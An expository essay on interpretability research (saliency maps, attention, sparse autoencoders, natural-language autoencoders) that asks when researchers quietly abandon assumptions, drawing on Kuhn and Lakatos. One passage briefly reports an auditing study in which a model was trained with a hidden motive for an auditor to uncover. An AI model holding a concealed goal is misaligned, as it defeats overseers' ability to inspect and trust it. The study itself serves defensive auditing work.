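# How interpretability research abandons assumptions without announcing it

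## Interpretability methods and what they take for granted

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what neural networks learn from their training data and how they turn an input into an output. It is needed because developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Since about 2013, researchers have produced a succession of methods for looking inside these networks. Each method turns some quantity in the network into a picture, a score or a sentence, and depends on an assumption about what that quantity means. Researchers later stopped relying on several of these assumptions, sometimes after a public argument and sometimes while saying little or nothing about the change.

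### Inside a network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights. It consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. With that function, a neuron that receives the numbers 3 and 1 and has the weights 2 and −1 outputs 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. This output is called the neuron's activation on that input, and the whole list of numbers a layer produces is also called an activation. An image classifier starts from pixel values and ends with one score per category. A language model starts from tokens (words or pieces of words) and ends with a score for every token that might come next.

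A gradient measures how fast one number in this calculation changes when another changes slightly. In the example, raising the first input from 3 to 3.1 raises the output from 5 to 5.2, so the gradient of the output with respect to that input is 2. Training uses the gradients of the network's error with respect to its weights to adjust each weight in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over many examples. The same method also gives the gradient of an output with respect to each pixel or token of the input. These gradients were the basis of the first saliency maps, which are pictures or score lists meant to show how strongly each part of an input influenced an output.

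The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. If $h_\ell$ stands for the stream after layer $\ell$, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

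where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the layer's attention part has made its addition. Because the layers only add, the stream at any depth equals the numbers the token started with plus everything the earlier parts wrote. Researchers can therefore ask what each part contributed, which is one reason they find transformers convenient to study.

The first part of a layer, attention, moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. In most language models, a head compares a token with itself and the tokens before it, and converts the comparisons into attention weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The head then gathers information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. At the word "it" in "the cup broke because it fell", a head might give "cup" a weight of 0.7 and spread the rest over "it" and the other earlier words. The second part,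 the MLP (multilayer perceptron), handles each token separately. It passes the token's numbers through a wide layer of neurons and adds the result back into the stream. In a transformer, "neuron" usually means a unit in this wide layer.

### The number behind a heat map

A spam filter might block the message "Your parcel is waiting, pay the fee here", and an explanation tool that colours the words might make "pay" and "fee" darkest. Most people would conclude that the filter blocked the message because of those two words, which assumes that the number behind the colours tracks what the filter used. If the tool instead coloured each word by how often it appears in known spam, the map would look just as sensible, but readers would learn about spam rather than about the filter. The map would look exactly the same for a filter that ignores the wording and goes by the sender's address.

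Real tools calculate their scores from the model, but in very different ways. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists five families of tools for text. Some delete or mask a word and record how the output changes. Some compute gradients, and some fit a simple model that imitates the network near one input. Others use a technique from game theory to average a word's contribution over many combinations of words, and the rest read off the attention weights. All five produce the same kind of display, with one score per token, so nobody can tell from the display alone which assumption it depends on.

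### Faithful and plausible explanations

The spam map is convincing but wrong about the filter. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020; NLP is natural language processing) gave the field its standard terms for this problem. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either without the other. For instance, a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote will tend to produce reasonable-sounding ones, but nothing guarantees that they describe the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge reads a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasons.

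Usefulness does not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People using it would make better decisions, because the highlighted punctuation would alert them to the model's errors, but none of its heat maps would accurately show how the model reached its answer. Sun therefore treats utility as separate from plausibility and faithfulness.

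Faithfulness is hard to measure because grading an explanation requires knowing what the model really did, which is usually unknown. Asking people to rate explanations only measures plausibility. Comparing explanations with the reasons people would give for the correct answer also fails, because a model's mistakes need explaining too, and its reasons may not be human ones.

So researchers test indirectly, and the tests carry assumptions of their own. Jacovi and Goldberg found three underneath the tests then in use:

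- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently then counts as unfaithful.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Explanations that swing between near-identical cases then count against a method.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. Heat maps can be faithful only under some such condition, and researchers test them by erasing the supposedly important parts.

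They presented these assumptions as descriptions of practice and declined to endorse the third. The first also looks weak. Barez and colleagues note that two models with identical behaviour may compute it in radically different ways, one using sound features of the task and the other using brittle shortcuts. A method that explained those two models differently might be working correctly.

Jacovi and Goldberg also thought a yes-or-no verdict unproductive, because every explanation simplifies and so fails somewhere, and a critic can nearly always find a counterexample. They asked for degrees of faithfulness instead, by task or by type of input. Researchers have not agreed on a scale. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes current criteria that give conflicting results for the same explanation, and traces the conflicts to choices that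 the general idea of faithfulness leaves open: what the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. A finding that a method is unfaithful may therefore depend on the test used.

### From saliency maps to text descriptions

Modern work on the internals of neural networks began with images, and two lines of it appeared within weeks of each other. In November 2013, Zeiler and Fergus showed which image patterns activate particular parts of a classifier, and covered portions of a picture to see which ones mattered for the result (*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*). In December, Simonyan and colleagues computed a saliency map for a single image and category (*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*). Davies and Khakzar argue in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) that saliency and related methods drew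 more of the attention because most networks at the time were classifiers, and the obvious question about a classifier is why it gave a particular picture a particular label.

Researchers also continued to study individual neurons. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2015 and 2016 in which researchers inspected neurons in text-processing networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets, line length or negation. In vision, the Network Dissection project systematically matched neurons to concepts that people had labelled in images. Between 2016 and 2019 many language researchers turned to probing, training a simple classifier on a network's activations to see whether a property such as part of speech can be read from them. From 2017 Chris Olah and colleagues published studies in the online journal *Distill* on what neurons respond to. In 2020 they launched a programme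 called Circuits, in which they treated a network as a set of understandable features joined into understandable algorithms.

Attention entered machine translation in the mid-2010s, before transformers existed, and researchers soon plotted its weights as a sort of explanation. These plots became more common with the arrival of the transformer and then of BERT, a widely studied early transformer for language. By 2019 researchers were openly disputing whether the weights explain anything.

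Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore looked for a better unit than the neuron, and many settled on the direction, a fixed combination of many neurons' activations. They call a property that the model represents internally a feature, and often assume that features are directions. Dictionary learning searches for features by writing each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned list. The mathematics goes back to research on sparse coding in the 1990s. In 2023 researchers applied dictionary learning to language models using a small auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and by mid-2024 they were extracting millions of candidate features from very large models.

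The latest method replaces the list with prose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) describes training one copy of a language model to turn an activation into a written description and a second copy to rebuild the activation from only that description. Training rewards an accurate rebuild but does not directly reward a faithful description, because there is no known correct description to compare against. Anthropic acknowledges in its announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check a description of it directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives the example of a description in which the model decides to soften bad news, which is highly plausible but could still be unfaithful.

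Researchers can partly get around this by planting the answer themselves. Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive and had an automated auditor look for it. The auditor succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with the text descriptions and in fewer than 3 percent without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. This is good evidence that the descriptions help an investigation but weaker evidence that any one of them is true, and Anthropic reads them for recurring themes and seeks confirmation from other methods.

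In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more weight on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components.

### Separate communities

These methods came from more than one field. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes research communities that worked on similar problems for years with limited contact. Around 2020, "machine learning" still largely meant image classification, and "interpretability" largely meant saliency. Language researchers had their own workshop from 2018. They occasionally borrowed saliency methods but relied more on probes, attention maps and neuron studies.

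Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" while working on vision models, to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which were attracting growing scepticism. His group turned to language models in 2021, and a new community formed around its work. Many members came from outside language research and cared about the risks of advanced AI. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Language researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing old tools. Yonatan Belinkov, who studies language models at the Technion in Israel, objected in 2023 that one paper ignored about five years of relevant work. The boundary has since blurred, and "mechanistic" can now mean a causal account of a network's workings, any look at its internals, membership of the newer community, or interpretability as a whole.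 Mechanistic researchers now use gradient-based attribution, which the term originally excluded.

The split between research communities affects what can be found in the written record. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched Web of Science, an index of academic publications, and found 960 works on "interpretable machine learning" for 2024 but only 23 that matched both "mechanistic interpretability" and "machine learning". They attribute such gaps partly to work that appears only on blogs and forums, and partly to researchers who do not use the label. Researchers in one community could easily have missed a change of mind in another.

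### Four assumptions

Each of the main methods in this history came with an assumption about what its numbers mean.

1. **Gradients:** the gradient of an output with respect to the input shows which parts of that input the model used.
2. **Attention weights:** the tokens that receive the most attention are the ones that explain the model's output.
3. **Single neurons:** each neuron stands for one concept, so that a person can describe what a network represents by labelling its neurons one at a time.
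4. **Learned dictionaries:** the entries that dictionary learning finds in a model's activations are the features the model itself computes with.

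## What it means to abandon an assumption quietly

Anyone who says that researchers quietly abandoned one of these four assumptions is making several claims at once, and any of them could be wrong. Quiet abandonment requires all of the following:

1. The people who held the assumption stated it in a text that has a date.
2. Their later methods no longer rely on it, or contradict it.
3. They published no statement giving it up.
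4. A change of subject or of tools does not explain the shift by itself.

In an invented example, a team in 2019 studies a language model that reads loan applications. The team writes that the larger the numbers in a word's activation, the more the model relied on that word, and it ranks the words of every application by this "size score". By 2022 the team has quietly abandoned its assumption about activation size. It still explains loan decisions, but now it deletes each word in turn and records how much the decision changes. Size scores no longer appear in its papers, and the team has not given a reason in any paper, post or talk.

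### What each condition rules out

The dated text guards against reading an assumption back into old work, which is easy to do. In 2024 Davies and Khakzar spelled out the one-neuron-one-concept assumption behind many single-neuron studies and warned that nothing guarantees it. Their account is good evidence that the methods needed the assumption, but it does not show that a particular researcher believed it. People also do not always hold the assumptions they write down. Jacovi and Goldberg listed three and declined to endorse one of them.

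A useful check on a later method is whether it would still make sense if the assumption were false. Deleting words would still make sense, because it measures the effect on the decision directly, so the loan team no longer relies on size. If the team had instead started rescaling every activation to the same size before analysing it, the new method would contradict the old assumption, because rescaling removes the quantity that was supposed to matter.

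Researchers can give up an assumption in any public text, including a blog post, a forum comment or a recorded talk. One sentence is enough if it identifies the assumption and says that they no longer accept it. A paper that only reports better results from deletion doesn't count, because a good method can perform worse than another without being based on a mistake.

The last condition matters a great deal in a field that changed its subject. According to Davies and Khakzar, the move from saliency methods to mechanistic work came when large pre-trained models arrived and many researchers turned from explaining single outputs to asking what a model had learned in training. Someone who stopped publishing saliency maps during those years may have thought them sound but wanted to study something else. Davies and Khakzar regard the two kinds of work as complementary. A researcher who returns to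 the old question but avoids the old tool would be stronger evidence of an abandoned assumption. A change of tools can also be misleading if the old tool no longer works with the model. If the loan team's next model is available only through a web service that hides its activations, the team cannot compute size scores, whatever it believes about them.

### Refuted, retracted, announced or narrowed

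Researchers can abandon an assumption without anyone refuting it, or keep relying on it after critics have refuted it. A retraction withdraws a particular paper, often because of an error in the data, and may not affect the assumption behind it. Conversely, the loan team's 2019 paper could remain unretracted for decades after everyone had stopped believing in size scores. In an announced change, the team says publicly what it is dropping or downgrading and why, as Google DeepMind did in 2025 and Anthropic did in 2026 for parts of their interpretability work.

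Narrowing an assumption is harder to classify. If the loan team writes in 2021 that size shows reliance only for nouns, it has publicly given up part of its claim and still works from the rest. The problem arises when a claim shrinks over several papers and the team never mentions the earlier, broader version in any of them. The team may end up defending a claim that nobody would have disputed in 2019.

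A field's methods can also change because new researchers join it. Suppose twenty people start studying loan models and use deletion from the start, while the original team never changes its mind. Most papers will then ignore size scores, although no one has abandoned an assumption. This may have happened in interpretability, since many newcomers joined the mechanistic community.

### Originators, the research community and users

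To say that an assumption was abandoned quietly, we have to specify who was silent. It could be the originators, the research community or the users. The originators are the people who first stated the assumption. The research community adopted it, taught it and built on it. Users apply the method without doing research on it, and might include a bank's compliance office, a hospital or a regulator.

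Each of these parties can treat the assumption differently. Suppose that in 2020 a critic shows that the loan model gives its largest activations to commas, and that deleting the commas changes no decisions. The critique wins a prize and hundreds of papers cite it. The originators switch to deletion without ever replying. The bank's staff, who do not follow the research, go on printing size scores in letters to rejected applicants. The research community has given up the assumption openly, the originators have given it up quietly, and the bank has not given it up.

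Each party also leaves a different kind of record. Originators leave papers and posts that anyone can search. No one speaks for a whole community, so its view has to be inferred from review articles, tutorials and the methods that new papers use without defending them. Users leave manuals, contracts and official guidance. The four conditions apply to originators and to anyone else who endorsed the assumption in print. Most users never endorsed it in print, and their silence is relevant to how much harm an abandoned assumption can do.

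### Where a shift shows in the methods

If nobody announces a change, the evidence for it has to come from choices of method. The table lists six signs and illustrates each with a different invented version of the loan team's 2022 paper.

| What changes | The 2019 paper | The 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Unit studied | Scores single words | Scores whole clauses |
| Default tool | Computes size scores | Deletes words and runs the model again |
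| Baseline | Compares size scores with a random ranking | Treats size scores as the ranking a new tool must beat |
| Success measure | Loan officers find the highlighted words sensible | Removing the highlighted words changes the decision |
| Error term | Makes reliance proportional to size | Adds a remainder that size does not explain |
| Wording | Size "shows which words the model relied on" | Size "may point to words worth checking" |

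The error term is the easiest to miss. Let $r_i$ be the model's reliance on word $i$, $s_i$ the size of that word's activation and $c$ a constant. The earlier and later papers then say, respectively,

$$r_i = c\,s_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_i = c\,s_i + e_i.$$

Two words with equally large activations must matter equally under the first equation, but the second lets them matter by different amounts because $e_i$ can differ between them. The larger this remainder is, the more the team has conceded. If it accounts for 5 percent of the variation in reliance, the old assumption is still a good approximation. If it accounts for 60 percent, activation size is only a rough guide to reliance.

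None of these signs proves much alone. Softer wording is the weakest, since reviewers often ask for it and careful writers adopt it anyway. A new default tool may just take fewer resources. A new success measure is stronger evidence because it changes what would count as failure. The loan team, for example, switched from testing plausibility to testing faithfulness. Several signs in the same team's work, appearing soon after a published criticism, are much stronger evidence than any one alone.

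### Kuhn on how scientists give up a paradigm

Scientists dropped ideas without announcing it long before anyone studied neural networks, so quiet abandonment may just be normal science. Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) gives the best-known account of how such changes happen. In what Kuhn called normal science, a community uses a shared paradigm, roughly a body of theory, methods and model solutions, to solve puzzles. When a scientist fails to solve a puzzle, colleagues blame the scientist rather than the paradigm.

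Physicists can be very patient when a theory doesn't match observation. For sixty years after Newton's first calculation, his theory predicted only half of the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point in its orbit closest to the earth. Nobody took proposals to change the law of gravity very seriously, and in 1750 Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics. Physicists also knew that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory, but they set the problem aside, and general relativity eventually accounted for it.

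According to Kuhn, scientists reject a paradigm only by accepting another, after comparing both with nature and with each other. He argued that someone who drops a paradigm without replacing it has left science, and that colleagues will see "the carpenter who blames his tools". Kuhn also thought scientists extremely rarely admit a breakdown openly. One of his examples is a private letter that the physicist Wolfgang Pauli wrote to a friend in the months before Heisenberg's new quantum mechanics, saying that physics was terribly confused and that he wished he had been a movie comedian.

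A change of paradigm becomes hard to see afterwards, because textbook authors rewrite their books around the new paradigm and present earlier scientists as if they had been working on today's problems. Kuhn thought this was useful, since students need to learn current methods and can do so without the history. Scientists also keep using old words, which hides the change further. Many eighteenth-century chemists called salt water a compound, and after Dalton's atomic theory chemists called it a mixture. Both groups used both words, but applied them to different sets of substances.

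By Kuhn's account, a team that drops an assumption without comment once it has a replacement is behaving much as scientists usually do. But in the revolutions he describes, supporters of the new paradigm argue openly that it solves the problems that put the old one in crisis, so a shift in which nobody says what was wrong with the old method fits his examples less well. Kuhn was also describing sciences in which one paradigm dominates. Interpretability researchers have used several competing methods at once and have not agreed how to measure success, which looks more like the period he placed before a field's first paradigm.

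### Lakatos on the hard core and the protective belt

Kuhn described what scientists do, while Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, also wanted to know when what they do is rational. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) distinguished refuting a theory from rejecting it, which critics often confuse. He argued that all theories face counterexamples from the start, so a counterexample alone cannot be a reason to reject one.

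Imre Lakatos proposed judging whole research programmes, each a series of theories built on the same hard core of claims. Supporters decide not to count failed predictions against the core. When a prediction fails, they change the auxiliary hypotheses around the core, which Lakatos called the protective belt. In his imaginary example, a planet strays from the path that Newton's laws predict. A Newtonian keeps the laws and suggests that an unknown small planet is pulling the first one off course. When telescopes find nothing, he suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the small planet, and when a satellite finds no cloud, he blames the satellite's instruments.

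Lakatos distinguished good repairs from excuses by asking whether each new version of a theory predicts something new and whether some of those predictions come true. The small planet qualifies because astronomers can look for it. He called a programme progressive if it keeps passing this test and degenerating if it fails. He singled out repairs that only reinterpret words and leave the theory predicting less than before. The loan team would be making such a repair if it told the critic that size shows reliance "in a broad sense".

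Some simplifications are planned to be replaced from the start, and no one needs to announce the end of one that everyone expected to be temporary. Newton first modeled a single point-like planet moving around a fixed sun, although his own third law ruled that model out, and then moved to more realistic models. Lakatos concluded that Newton must have known his first versions were false.

In interpretability, the hard core might be that people can understand a network by breaking it into meaningful parts, and the belt might include the claim that those parts are single neurons. Moving from neurons to directions would then be a routine repair. But someone has to decide what belongs to the core, and can do so afterwards in whatever way makes the change look routine. Lakatos openly allowed historians this freedom in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*. He would include electron spin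 in Niels Bohr's 1913 programme because it fitted, though Bohr may not have thought of it, and he suggested putting what actually happened in the footnotes. Schindler's *Beyond footnotes* traces Lakatos's bad reputation for his use of history mostly to this suggestion, but defends much of his wider view as reasonable. Still, a study of what particular people said and when has to use the history in those footnotes as its evidence.

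### A duty to keep the score

Lakatos's history of Prout's hypothesis shows why it can matter that scientists abandon an idea openly. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. He knew of many exceptions and attributed them to impure samples. Jean Stas worked on the programme, tired of it, and concluded in 1860 that the idea had no foundation; chlorine's measured weight, for instance, was about 35.5. Marignac replied at once that imperfect experimental methods might explain the gap. In the 1880s William Crookes suggested that some measured weights were averages. He was right; chlorine, for example, is a mixture of atoms that behave alike chemically but differ in mass. The idea Stas abandoned later revived, and because he had rejected it in print, others could answer him.

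Stas was unusual only in speaking up. Lakatos wrote that setbacks lead most individual scientists to shelve a programme and join others with easier successes, and he did not treat this as a fault. In a 1971 essay he also held that a scientist may rationally stick to a degenerating programme even after a rival has overtaken it, but must not deny its poor public record. He wrote that the scores of rival programmes "must be recorded and publicly displayed at all times".

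The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry "Imre Lakatos" (2016) shows why the duty to be honest about failures matters so much in Lakatos's account. Paul Feyerabend, a friend and critic, objected that if Lakatos's standards forbade work on degenerating programmes, they would end some that were about to recover, and if they forbade nothing, they were hardly different from "anything goes". Lakatos answered that his standards appraise programmes and do not tell scientists what to do. That leaves honesty about failures as almost the only thing he still asks of a researcher. But he also said that journals should reject papers from degenerating programmes and that funders should refuse them money, which would give a struggling team a reason to keep quiet about its failures.

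So Kuhn would expect most cases of quiet abandonment, while Lakatos would accept them but ask whether the failure was recorded. Lakatos did not say who must keep that record. If the critic has already published the finding about commas, the failure is public and the loan team's silence hides little. The silence does more harm if the team found the same thing in its own unpublished experiments, because other researchers may then spend years on size scores before learning what the team already knew.

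### Three hard cases

Suppose the loan team's grant ends in 2020 and its members take other jobs. They publish nothing further on explanations, so outsiders have no later methods to compare with the earlier ones and can't tell whether the members had stopped trusting size scores. If one of them later explains loan decisions at another laboratory and uses only deletion, despite having access to the activations, that is some evidence that she stopped trusting size scores, but it isn't evidence about her former colleagues.

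Now suppose the team keeps computing size scores but calls them a quick way to find words worth testing. The team has kept the tool but dropped the assumption that size shows reliance, since a quick search can be useful without it. Counting how many papers use the tool would miss this change. If the team writes "We no longer take size to show reliance", it has announced the change. If its papers merely replace "relied on" with "worth testing", the case for quiet abandonment rests on wording, and is strong only if the team has also stopped drawing conclusions from the scores alone.

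The remaining case is a caveat that was there from the beginning. Suppose the 2019 paper warned that size might not reflect reliance in every layer of the model, and three years later the team stops using size scores for any layer. The caveat covered only part of what the team gave up, so it does not settle whether they abandoned the assumption quietly. It would if the paper had warned that size might not show reliance at all and the team had treated its rankings as guesses throughout. Often a paper has a cautious paragraph near the end and an abstract that leaves out the caution. The assumption then guided the work despite the hedge, and a fair account has to report both the claim and the hedge.

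### Why the most anyone can report is that no statement was found

One sentence in an old blog post is enough to prove that a team gave up an assumption publicly, but no search can prove that such a sentence doesn't exist. Researchers also explain themselves in talks, chat channels and replies to reviewers, and the mechanistic interpretability community did much of its early work outside journals. Posts disappear, and a statement may describe the assumption in words a search would miss.

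How much an empty search is worth depends on how likely it was to succeed. If $p$ is the chance, before searching, that a statement exists, and $d$ is the chance that the search would find an existing one, then the chance that one exists despite an empty search is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

Suppose $p$ is 50 percent. If a thorough search with a $d$ of 80 percent finds nothing, there is still about a 17 percent chance that the team made a statement. If $d$ is only 40 percent because most of the discussion took place in channels the search could not reach, the chance is about 38 percent.

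Asking the researchers helps, but their memories are less reliable than a dated text. Kuhn notes that John Dalton left three incompatible accounts of how he arrived at his atomic theory, and all three make him seem interested from early on in the chemical problems he later became famous for solving. A researcher who says in 2026 that she had doubts in 2019 may be right, but people who read her paper in 2020 couldn't have learned of those doubts from it.

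The claim "The team never said it had abandoned the assumption" is too strong. Others can check the claim "We found no such statement in the team's papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2022," and a single forgotten post could overturn it.

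## Saliency maps and what a gradient shows

Gradient-based saliency maps rest on the assumption that the inputs a model used are the ones its output is most sensitive to. The gradient measures this sensitivity exactly, but it does not by itself show which inputs the model used to reach its output.

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman used a linear model to explain why a gradient could measure a pixel's importance. If a class score is $S(I) = w^\top I + b$, where $I$ is the image written as a list of pixel values, then the size of each weight in $w$ gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any particular image, and the weights of that function are the gradient of the score at that image. They ranked pixels by the size of this gradient, presented the result as a ranking by influence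 on the score, and added that one can expect the top pixels to lie on the object.

To check this, they turned the maps into boxes around objects and entered a localisation contest. Their error was 46.4 percent, which is respectable for a network trained only on image labels. The winner, whose training had included object positions, had an error of 29.9 percent. The result shows that the maps tend to highlight objects, but a program that marked the most prominent thing in every picture would also do fairly well.

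### Four maps and their formulas

Let $S$ be the score for one class and $x$ the input. The plain gradient map is

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}.$$

These maps often look speckled, and several later methods gave cleaner pictures. Guided backpropagation changes the way a computer works out the gradient, which is to pass a signal backwards from the output to the input. At each ReLU (the function that replaces negative numbers with zero), the ordinary procedure blocks the signal if the neuron was off. Guided backpropagation also blocks it wherever the signal itself is negative. If $f^l$ is the activation at layer $l$ and $R^{l+1}$ the signal arriving from above,

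$$R^l = \mathbf{1}[f^l > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0]\;R^{l+1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. What reaches the pixels is no longer the gradient of the score.

Grad-CAM works at the last convolutional layer, which slides a set of small filters over the picture and produces one grid of activations, $A^k$, per filter. The method averages the gradient over the $Z$ positions of each grid to get a weight, and then adds up the weighted grids:

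$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E_{\text{CAM}}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

These grids are small, so the map is a coarse blob. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies it by the guided backpropagation map to recover detail.

Integrated gradients comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It compares the input with a baseline $x'$ that stands for missing information, such as a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line between them:

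$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The scores always sum to $S(x) - S(x')$, a property known as completeness. SmoothGrad can be combined with any of these methods. It averages the maps produced from many noisy copies of the input.

### When the gradient is zero

The function $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$ outputs 1 at the point $(1, 1)$. The inputs sum to 2, so a small change to either one doesn't change the output. Both gradients are therefore zero and the saliency map is blank, although the output would be 0 if both inputs were 0.

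Integrated gradients handles this case. On the line from a baseline of $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ both inputs equal $\alpha$, so the output is $\min(2\alpha, 1)$. The gradient for each input is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches one half, and zero from there on. Hence

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \mathrm{IG}_2 = (1-0)\left(\int_0^{1/2} 1\,d\alpha + \int_{1/2}^{1} 0\,d\alpha\right) = 0.5,$$

and the two scores add up to the full change in output.

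Researchers discussed this flaw, called saturation, in print within three years of the first saliency maps. Shrikumar and colleagues warned in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) that gradient-based maps can mislead where the local gradient is zero. Their follow-up, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), gives an example with two inputs whose gradients vanish once their sum passes 1. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for a general rule that plain gradients break. If an input and its baseline differ in one feature and get different predictions, that feature must receive a nonzero score.

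The example also shows that the word "used" is vague. Setting either input to zero leaves the output at 1, so deleting one input at a time gives both inputs a score of zero, as the gradient does. The 0.5 scores depend on a rule for sharing credit, and other rules are possible. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while another rule, from game theory, splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues admitted that preferring one answer seemed "somewhat subjective".

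### Random weights and shuffled labels

Sundararajan and colleagues had turned to principles because they could not devise an experiment that could distinguish a bad explanation from a badly behaved model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two tests that at least don't require a correct explanation for comparison. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the map at each stage. A map that explains what the network learned should change a lot. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them. Its accuracy on new images was no better than chance, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained network.

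They ran the first test in 17 stages on Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photos, and both tests on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the weight test because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no model. Other researchers had already found a likely reason in 2018, when they showed mathematically that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input picture under certain conditions. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) groups guided backpropagation with two related methods that also apply a ReLU to the backward signal.

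With the signs of the scores removed, integrated gradients maps still let a viewer make out the bird in one test photo after several stages of randomisation. But when the signs were kept, the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

Adebayo and colleagues reported both measures after a public dispute. Four of them had first published a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), that used scores without signs. In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) pointed out that nearly 80 percent of the pixels in a typical digit image are black. With a black baseline, $x_i - x'_i$ is zero at those pixels, so integrated gradients scores them zero for any network, and so many shared zeros push the correlation close to 1. The correlation fell to about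 0.4 when they counted only the other pixels, and to zero when they also kept the signs.

The reply was right about the statistic, and the workshop paper now has a note directing readers to the later paper for an answer. But the remaining correlation of 0.4 supports the critics on another point. Sundararajan and Taly found that multiplying one image by two unrelated sets of random numbers produces about the same correlation, 0.424. So part of what a viewer sees in such a map is the image itself, because the formula multiplies by it. Sundararajan and Taly also said they were claiming only that this experiment did not show the methods to be untrustworthy, not that the methods were trustworthy.

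### Removing pixels and retraining

A more direct test is to delete the pixels that a map ranks highest and see whether the classifier gets worse. But the classifier has never seen images with pixels deleted and may fail for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore replaced the top-ranked pixels with the average colour in both the training and the test images. They then trained new networks from scratch on the altered training images, five times for each condition. If the map found the important pixels, the new networks should do badly.

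With 90 percent of pixels removed at random, the original ImageNet classifier was 0.5 percent accurate, while a retrained one reached 63.53 percent, not far below the 76.68 percent accuracy on intact images. The table gives the retrained accuracy after removing the top 90 percent of pixels by each ranking, where a lower figure means a better map.

| How the pixels were ranked | ImageNet accuracy (percent) |
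|---|---|
| At random | 63.53 |
| Edge filter | 65.94 |
| Plain gradient | 66.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 |
| Plain gradient, squared and averaged over 15 noisy copies | 11.09 |

The first three gradient methods did worse than chance, but the method in the last row also uses only gradients. Squaring a single map helped only slightly, and ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages without squaring, did no better than chance. Hooker and colleagues did not know why combining squaring with averaging worked so well. They also disclosed that the squared version was the default in SmoothGrad's public code, although no publication had described it. People who ran the code were therefore using a different method from the one they had read about, one that scored far better on this test.

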